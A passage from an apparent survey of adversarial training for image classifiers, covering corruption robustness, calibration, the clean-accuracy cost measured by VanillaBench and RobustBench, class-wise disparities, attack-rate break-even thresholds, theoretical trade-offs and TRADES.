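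Training with Gaussian noise on half of the images scored higher than adversarial training, at 85.0%, but almost entirely because it did better on the noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions it averaged 83.9%, almost the same as adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore helps about as much on blur, weather and digital corruptions, even though the network has not seen any of the test corruptions during training.

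Adversarial training also achieves this result without clean images in the batch, because it avoids the σ-overfitting that comes with adding noise to every image. An attacker may choose any change within the budget, however small, so adversarial training lowers the loss across the whole range of allowed changes. Kireev and colleagues found that mixing in clean images made little difference.

They also tested a simpler explanation, that adversarial training just makes the loss less steep around each image. Penalising steep slopes directly has nearly the same effect as adversarial training when the perturbation budget is small enough. This penalty raised accuracy only to about 78%, so a less steep loss can't account for the whole gain.

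To handle the conflict between clean and attacked images, AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues (2020), trains on both but gives each its own normalisation layers. It uses only the layers for clean images at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as ordinary l-infinity training. Its accuracy on fog was 88.2%, almost as high as a standard network's, and its clean accuracy was 94.7%, against 93.3% for ordinary l-infinity training. But it gave less protection against noise and took up to 50% longer to train.

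Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison with multi-step PGD training at budgets from 1/255 to 12/255. Their results on CIFAR-10-C include:

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 58.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 68.5% |

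The decline after 2/255 supports Kireev and colleagues' finding that small budgets work best. The gains over standard training are much less reliable, because the standard networks were weak. The standard ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.8% for the network trained at 2/255, and had trained for at most 50 epochs instead of 200. Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 scored 74.6%. Against that baseline, adversarial training's advantage would be about one point at 8/255 and would disappear at 9/255.

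### Attacks on the network's internal signals

Since l2 attacks gave better results than l-infinity ones, Kireev and colleagues tried a measure closer to how people judge similarity. The learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, runs two images through a network and compares the signals at several layers:

d(x, x′)² = α₁‖φ₁(x) − φ₁(x′)‖² + … + α_L‖φ_L(x) − φ_L(x′)‖²

Here φ₁ to φ_L are the signals at the chosen layers, and the α values set how much each layer counts. Shifting the picture slightly can change many pixels but usually changes the signals at later layers much less. For most types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, though not for noise, LPIPS also tracks a network's error rate across severity levels better than l2 distance does.

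Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow because checking the distance requires running a network. Kireev and colleagues' method avoids this search by taking one gradient step that directly changes the signals at several layers, with a separate limit for each layer. The resulting signals need not be ones that a real image could produce. Training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours with this method, compared with 1.3 hours for ordinary single-step adversarial training and 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method.

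This version scores 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points more than l2 training. The difference is small but probably real, since three runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.2 points. The method is more useful as an addition to augmentation. It raised the accuracy of AugMix from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 59.3% to 61.1% on corrupted ImageNet-100. Some of its protection is therefore different from what augmentation provides.

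### Confidence on corrupted images

A network that is often wrong on foggy or noisy pictures does less damage if it is also less confident about them. Kireev and colleagues measured how closely confidence matches accuracy using the expected calibration error. They sorted a network's answers into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The error is zero when confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time.

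On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network's calibration error was 16.6%. Training on l2 attacks lowered it to 10.5%, and training on internal signals lowered it to 9.9%. A standard fix, dividing all the logits by a constant chosen on clean images, lowered the error to 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the l2-trained one. On clean images, l2 training raised the error slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%.

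Calibration error kept falling as the training budget grew, even after accuracy had begun to drop. A classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but useless, so low calibration error is useful only with good accuracy. The networks with the best-tuned budgets had both on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-100, l2 training reduced calibration error slightly, from 10.0% to 9.4%, but l-infinity training raised it to 12.4%. Kireev and colleagues' claim that adversarial training substantially improves calibration holds for CIFAR-10 but not for their larger images.

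### Small gains and large losses on ImageNet

Tuning the budget achieves much less on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | Mildest corruptions | Most severe corruptions | All severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 86.6% | 70.9% | 25.4% | 47.5% |
| l-infinity attacks | 86.5% | 70.6% | 27.4% | 47.7% |
| l2 attacks | 86.3% | 70.1% | 27.9% | 48.4% |
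| attacks on internal signals | 86.5% | 71.6% | 27.1% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 83.8% | 73.8% | 34.8% | 55.2% |

The best gain from training with norm-bounded attacks is 0.9 points, compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-10-C. The 0.9-point gain comes entirely from the more severe corruptions, since l2 training does slightly worse than standard training on the mildest ones. Training with Gaussian noise helps far more, although part of its lead again comes from the noise corruptions.

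The gain may be smaller on ImageNet-C because its Gaussian noise is stronger, with a standard deviation of up to 0.38, compared with about 0.1 in CIFAR-10-C. By Ford and colleagues' formula, the same increase in distance to the nearest error prevents fewer mistakes when the noise is stronger. This would explain only the results for noise, and Kireev and colleagues did not test why accuracy on the other corruptions improved so little.

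The loss on full ImageNet at a large budget also appears in newer work. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs on ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03, which is about 8/255 and twice the usual ImageNet budget. Average error on ImageNet-C rose by 13.4 points, from 58.1% to 71.4%. They report this as a 23% loss in corruption robustness, which is the relative increase in error. Error on clean images rose by 11.3 points, so most of the increase in ImageNet-C error again accompanied a general loss of accuracy.

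Amerehi and Healy limited the rise in corruption error by giving each attacked image an extra label that marks it as altered. The error still rose to 66.4%, well above that of the standard network. They also report an error of 32.7% under attack, which would beat the strongest ImageNet model on RobustBench even though their attack used about twice the perturbation budget. A result that good from ten epochs of fine-tuning suggests gradient masking, and they tested the network only with PGD.

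### Which disagreements remain

The perturbation size used in training explains most of the disagreement between results on CIFAR-10. Small perturbations give clear gains, while at 8/255 the gains on noise and some blurs roughly cancel the losses on fog, contrast and clean images. Ford and colleagues found a net gain at 8/255, while Kireev and colleagues, using different networks and training settings, found a net loss of less than a point. The net effect is so close to zero that these differences in setup could easily change its sign.

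The choice of corruptions matters as much, because the benchmark score is an average over 15 of them. Noise makes up a fifth of the standard benchmark and accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. The adversarially trained network would do better than the standard one on a test for noisy camera sensors, but worse on a test for driving in fog, at every budget that Kireev and colleagues tried.

The dataset also matters, even after tuning. Kireev and colleagues used the same type of network and the same search for a good budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and the results still differed. They used only 100 ImageNet classes because a full search would have taken too much computation. The networks that lost ten points on full ImageNet had budgets that weren't tuned for corruptions. A smaller budget would probably reduce those losses, but the ImageNet-100 results give little reason to expect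 a large gain.

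## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Fine-tuning on a distortion usually leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, but adversarial training nearly always lowers it. Papers rarely show by how much, because they report the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy without a standard model's for comparison. Bunzel built VanillaBench to provide that comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

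### Which standard model to compare with

The best standard classifiers in VanillaBench are 99.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Comparing a robust model with these shows what a user gives up by not choosing the most accurate model available. But the best classifiers also differ from the robust models in size, design and training data, so the comparison overstates the effect of adversarial training itself. A standard network with the same architecture is a fairer reference, and Bunzel found a published accuracy for the exact architecture of 90 models. The table gives mean losses of clean accuracy in percentage points:

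| Dataset and attack budget | Exact matches | Mean loss, exact matches | Smallest and largest loss, exact matches | Mean loss against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 and 15.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 and 7.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 and 21.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | a gain of 0.4, and 20.5 | 17.9 |

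The last column covers all 186 models. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the clean accuracy gap to the best standard model shrinks by about half when the compared models have the same architecture.

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. The loss is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

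### The most robust models and the trend by year

The ten most robust models in each category have these mean clean accuracies:

| Dataset and attack | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best standard model | Points below the median standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.65% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 93.80% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 74.87% | 21.2 | 15.1 |
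| ImageNet, l-infinity | 77.94% | 13.1 | 4.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the ten models most robust to l-infinity attacks lose only about half as much clean accuracy as the average robust model. Across these models, greater robustness doesn't come with lower clean accuracy. The leading teams trained larger networks on far more images, which raised both robustness and clean accuracy.

Mean clean accuracy has also risen over time:

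| Year | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | no models |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 62.56% |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 60.25% |
| 2021 | 88.39% | no models |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 72.64% |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 75.88% |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 77.35% |

Some of the CIFAR-10 means cover only a few RobustBench models. The 2018 figure is Mądry and colleagues' network alone, and the 2023 figure averages four models. Most of the dip in 2020 comes from one small network with a clean accuracy of 44.73%; the other 24 models average 86.2%. The fall in 2024 comes from three models trained without synthetic images; the other seven average 93.7%. On ImageNet, some of the rise comes from newer architectures that are also more accurate under standard training, so the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has probably shrunk by less than the table suggests.

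### How reliable the comparison is

For 94 models, Bunzel found no standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one, which can be a poor match. For WideResNet-70-16, a very large network that several leading teams used, Bunzel substituted the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better, so this substitution understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel puts the most robust model, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The mean CIFAR-100 loss over all matches, 17.5 points, is therefore too high, and the figures from exact matches are more reliable.

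The exact matches also have weaknesses. VanillaBench uses 96.0% as the standard accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists a standard model of that design at 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2024 has 92.16% clean accuracy, which is 3.8 points below the first figure and 2.6 below the second. Many robust models also used extra or synthetic images that the standard networks weren't trained on, which hides part of the accuracy loss from adversarial training. The ImageNet references mostly come from older training recipes, which may explain why one robust model appears to beat its standard counterpart.

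Bunzel also reports the best standard accuracy among models trained without extra data, but it equals the best overall accuracy on all three datasets. The ImageNet figure of 91.0% appears to belong to CoCa, a model trained on a huge outside collection of images and captions. The filter for extra data therefore seems to have failed, at least for the top entries. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. In one, Bunzel writes that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean is 87.49%. These mistakes don't affect the exact-match averages, which still suggest a typical loss of about eight points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under l-infinity attacks.

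### A larger budget costs more

The clearest evidence comes from studies that trained one architecture several times, changing only the perturbation budget. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, did this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using l2 attacks. Clean accuracy was 95.25% with standard training, 92.77% at a budget of 0.25 and 81.62% at 1.0. Accuracy on the clean training images fell slightly more, from 99.98% to 97.23% and then 86.03%, so the loss isn't simply a failure to generalise to new images.

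*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) gives the same kind of comparison on ImageNet, with 90 epochs of training for every network. Clean accuracy at each l-infinity budget was:

| Network | Standard | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% | 63.46% | 59.63% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% | 72.05% | 69.10% | 63.86% | 54.53% |
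| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97% | 75.82% | 74.65% | 72.35% | 68.41% | 60.82% |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17.3 points for ResNet-18, 11.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.6 for the wider network. ResNet-18 therefore loses about twice as much as the wider network. The loss grows a little more slowly than the budget. For ResNet-50, raising the budget eightfold, from 1/255 to 8/255, makes the loss just under six times as large.

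Adversarial training with a very small l2 budget barely lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-50 was 75.59% accurate at a budget of 0.05 and 70.43% at 1.0, which is 5.4 points lower than with standard training. Sanyal and colleagues' network lost 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0, but the same budget is stronger there because the images are smaller. Spread evenly, an l2 change of 1.0 moves each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 input by about 4.6 steps out of 255, and each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input by about 0.7 steps.

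### Some classes lose far more than others

An average loss can hide much larger losses in particular classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared a standard PreActResNet-18 with one trained on PGD attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They list the two classes with the highest error rates under standard training and the two with the lowest:

| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarially trained | Increase in points | Error under attack, adversarially trained |
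|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

Under attack, the standard network got every image in these classes wrong. Cats lose the most clean accuracy and also gain the least protection.

In relative terms, the pattern is less lopsided. The error rate roughly tripled for cats but grew 3.4-fold for cars. Some of the widening could reflect a general rise in errors that affects already difficult classes most. Xu and colleagues constructed a case where this explanation doesn't apply. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, one of them more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Adversarial training moves the best straight boundary towards the harder class. With their illustrative values, the harder class's clean error rises from about 1.1% to 1.5%, while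 the easier class's falls from about 0.8% to 0.5%. The average hardly changes, so adversarial training can favour easy classes even without a general loss of accuracy. The example doesn't show how much of the gap on real photographs arises this way.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found very similar patterns of strong and weak classes across several architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made little difference. They suggest that cats and dogs do badly because the two look alike. Their standard networks already had gaps between classes, and adversarial training widened them.

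In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) report a similar ranking of classes for robustness instead of clean accuracy. They scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from the l2 leaderboard by how far each model's probability for the correct class exceeds its highest probability for a wrong one. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the models, and car was the strongest in ten. More robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This is partly a result of the measure, because a model that scores near zero in every class can't have a large gap.

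The spread of error across classes grows less on ImageNet. In Amerehi and Healy's experiment, the mean clean error rose by about half, from 20.87% to 32.17%, but the standard deviation across classes rose only from 15.65 to 17.78 points. The standard deviation rose by a similar amount when they used corrected labels, so mislabelled test images don't explain the change.

### When the protection is worth the loss

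Whether a robust model makes fewer mistakes in use depends on how many of its inputs are attacked. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work out the break-even point. If a share ρ of inputs is attacked, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

Let Δacc be the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up and Δrob the accuracy it gains under attack. The robust model is right more often only when

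ρ > Δacc ÷ (Δacc + Δrob)

Take a standard CIFAR-10 model with 96% clean accuracy and none under attack. The average l-infinity model in VanillaBench has 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, so its threshold is 8.51 ÷ (8.51 + 53.44), or about 14%. For the most robust model, with 93.6% and 75.28%, it is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 75.28), or about 3%. Overall accuracy at different attack rates is:

| Share of inputs attacked | Standard model | Average robust model | Most robust model |
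|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.0% | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 87.1% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| 14% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 84.4% |

After a stronger attack, RobustBench lowered the most robust model's listed robust accuracy to 73.10%, but this barely changes the model's threshold. The choice of standard model matters much more. The threshold is 1.5% against RobustBench's standard network, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, and 7.3% against a classifier with 99.5%. On ImageNet, the threshold for the average robust model is about 15% of inputs attacked.

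Samsinger and colleagues calculated attack-rate thresholds of about 17% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 10% for the early "free" adversarial training. In the comparison with "free" training, standard training is best below 10%, training on each batch twice is best from 10% to about 30%, and the more robust version, which repeats each batch eight times, is best above that. They suggest that real attack rates may be as low as 1%, though they give no measurements. At that rate, standard training would be a better choice than either robust model in the table above.

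The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which often isn't true in security. If a mistake on an attacked input is c times as harmful as one on a clean input, the threshold becomes Δacc ÷ (Δacc + c × Δrob). With c = 10, it falls to about 1.6% for the average robust model and 0.3% for the most robust one. The loss of clean accuracy could therefore be justified for a content filter that attackers are determined to get past, even if attacks are rare, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

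The formula also assumes that attacks stay within the tested budget and norm. Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity training added only about three points of accuracy against rotations and shifts. With that gain and the average model's loss of clean accuracy, about 74% of inputs would have to be attacked before the defence improved overall accuracy. The threshold also rises when attacks are weak enough that the standard model already withstands some of them.

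An attacker with a copy of the model can test attacked images privately and submit only those that fool it. Both models then have zero robust accuracy on the submitted images, and the defence helps only by making successful images harder to find.

The threshold differs between classes. With Xu and colleagues' error rates, the robust network is right more often on ships if more than about 5% of ship pictures are attacked. The threshold is 6% for cars, 34% for dogs and 58% for cats.

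## Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight percentage points, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Some argue that ordinary classifiers get part of their accuracy from features an attacker can easily reverse, so a robust classifier has to do without them. Others think a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and attribute the loss to limited data or imperfect training.

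### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness and clean accuracy conflict in the simple task that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted, which has one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose again that the strong clue equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and that there are 10,000 weak clues with standard deviation 1. This time, each weak clue has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction.

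The average of the weak clues also has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A classifier that follows the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, more often than one that follows the strong clue.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of the average to 0.03 on the wrong side while hardly changing the strong clue. The shift cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%.

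No cleverer rule escapes the problem. If the strong clue is right with probability p, and a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because the attacker can make the weak clues look exactly as they would for the other class. The weak clues then contradict the strong clue, just as they do in the 5% of clean inputs where the strong clue is misleading. Following the strong clue on those clean inputs is always a mistake, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can do so on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is right only if it follows the strong clue. It does so on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs where that clue is correct, or 19% of all inputs.

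The limit on robust accuracy rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier can reach 95% on both by using only the strong clue. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with slightly more informative weak clues, adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely on the strong clue alone, while standard training gives it over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to the best possible classifier.

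"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

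### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain such weak clues too. By a feature f they mean any number that a model can compute from an image. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

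useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ ∈ S of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

In the task above, each weak clue is useful but fragile, because it scores 0.03 on the first measure but −0.03 on the second. The strong clue scores 0.90 and 0.84.

To find out whether fragile features help with real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
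2. Alter the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

They used CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet animals grouped into a few broad classes:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet animals test accuracy |
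|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row, with fixed targets, is especially informative because everything a person can see in those images points to the wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. With random targets, the visible evidence can help a little, but that can't explain the result with fixed targets.

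In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. A network trained normally on the new images had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to build the images instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

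They also worked out how adversarial training weakens fragile features when the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of equal spread. The best classifier for clean inputs divides the distance between the class centres along each feature by that feature's variance. A feature with very little spread can therefore get a large weight even if the centres are close together. Against an l2 attacker with a small budget, and with independent features, training behaves as if each variance v were

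v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the budget. With 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes about 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137. If the centres are equally far apart on both features, the second feature's weight falls from 100 times the first's to about nine times. The original weights were the best ones for clean inputs, so the new ones lower clean accuracy.

Some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, or blind spots specific to one set of weights. Removing a blind spot need not lower clean accuracy, whereas giving up a useful feature usually does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the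 fragile features are. If they were as good as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Robustness and clean accuracy can be compatible even where fragile features exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which standard training learns an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

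No such boundary exists in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε, which alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

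Sanyal and colleagues object that photographs are probably not like this, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes. They cite *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which found that in common image datasets, pictures of different classes differ by more than the usual attack budgets can make up. If any two pictures with different labels differ by more than 2ε, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest picture in the dataset will still label attacked versions of those pictures correctly, because each is within ε of its original and more than ε from every picture of another class.

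The separation result proves only that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the pictures in the dataset. Copying the nearest picture's label works badly on new photographs, because raw pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity in content, and nothing guarantees that training can find a better rule. People aren't perfectly robust either, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly showed their class after an attack within 8/255. Still, the separation result removes the simplest argument for an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, that the classes overlap within the attack budget.

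Sanyal and colleagues suspect that networks learn the wrong representation, one that allows decision boundaries too simple to stay a safe distance from each image. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict the groups directly and another to predict the 100 classes, then added up the second network's logits within each group. Neither network had adversarial training, but the second made fewer errors under attack at every budget they tried. Training on more detailed labels therefore gave some robustness without any change to the images.

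### Too few training images

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019, 2020) trace the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) explain in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that Raghunathan's group proved that fitting adversarial examples can raise clean error when training examples are scarce, even if every label is correct and no permitted change alters the true class. A robust network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each training image. This can make its predictions worse in the space between those regions, but little of that space remains when there are enough images.

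Their remedy is robust self-training. A standard network learns from the labelled images and then assigns labels to a large pool of unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets. Some of the assigned labels are wrong, but the method needs no further human labelling.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and their results seem to contradict this account. With very few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit vanished and the robust networks fell behind the standard ones. Both findings can hold if the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks. The experiment stopped at the size of the ordinary datasets, whereas self-training goes beyond it. But the results do rule out a loss that shrinks steadily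 with every added image.

Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy when data is scarce. In their linear example, one coordinate of each input is +6 or −6 depending on the label, and thousands of others are noise. The attacker may change only the informative coordinate, by less than 6, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate's sign is always right. But when there are fewer training examples than coordinates, a classifier can also separate the examples by memorising their noise.

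Adversarial training makes this worse. If the training attack moves the informative coordinate by 4.5, the classifier trains on values of only +1.5 and −1.5, and its weight on that coordinate relative to the noise falls to a quarter of what it was. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack, but it makes so many more mistakes on clean inputs that its total error under attack rises. Clarysse and colleagues proved that the error rises steadily with the training budget.

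They found the same effect in photographs. In one test, a pretrained ResNet-50 learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy when there were fewer than about 200 training images and raised it when there were more. When the attacker used motion blur, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with 20 images but raised it with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against a black 2×2 square also lowered robust accuracy, and searching more thoroughly for the square's worst position lowered it further.

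Unlike the usual small l-infinity changes, all these attacks remove visible information about the object, so the result doesn't undermine the gains on full CIFAR-10. It is still a warning for anyone who wants to adversarially fine-tune a network on a few dozen of their own pictures.

### Rare and mislabelled images

A standard network can memorise a mislabelled training image and still classify nearly all test images correctly. Sanyal and colleagues proved that memorising it makes every image close to it vulnerable to attack. Suppose the data form ten equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. By their theorem, about 5,300 training images are enough to put at least one wrong label in every cluster with 95% probability. A network that fits all the labels can then be fooled on every image by an attack of size 2ρ.

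Adversarial training prevents some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, about 9,000 in total. A standard network fitted every label in the training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them random. The adversarially trained network therefore still learned nearly nine in ten of the random labels.

The same resistance can lower clean accuracy. Networks have difficulty distinguishing an unusual cat from a mislabelled dog during training, and a robust network tends to learn neither example. A standard network memorises the unusual cat, so it recognises a similar cat in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues found such pairs of training and test images in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

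They also measured each image's self-influence, which is how much less likely a network is to classify the image correctly when trained without it. Images that only the robust network got wrong tended to have high self-influence, as expected for rare images.

This account probably explains a larger share of the loss at small budgets than at large ones. Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network got just under 3% of clean training images wrong at an l2 budget of 0.25, and 14% wrong at 1.0. The 3% could plausibly be mostly rare or mislabelled images, but it is hard to believe that 14% of the training images are that unusual, so the larger budget must also take away features needed to classify ordinary images.

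### TRADES and its weight

Whatever causes the loss, a trainer has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, makes this choice explicit. It starts from the fact that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but some permitted change flips the answer. No image falls into both groups, so

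robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean images it gets right that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Under 20-step PGD at about 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 40.3%, for a total of 53.0%. One TRADES network has a higher natural error, 15.1%, but a much lower boundary error, 28.3%, which brings the total down to 43.4%.

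Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful slope. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace each count with a smooth loss φ, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its input is negative. If f(x) is a score whose sign gives the network's answer, the natural error becomes φ(f(x)·y). The boundary error becomes the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over all permitted versions x′ of the image. When an attack flips the answer, the product f(x)·f(x′) is negative and φ is at least 1. The average of the second term is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error, and training can lower that bound.

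With many classes, the method uses cross-entropy for both terms:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's output on the clean image with the label, and the second compares its outputs on the clean and attacked images. PGD finds x′ by raising the second term, starting from a tiny random change to the clean image because the slope is zero when the two images are identical. The second term needs no label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images.

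The weight 1/λ sets the price of boundary error. A small weight favours clean accuracy, while a very large one favours a network that gives the same answer everywhere. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
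| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
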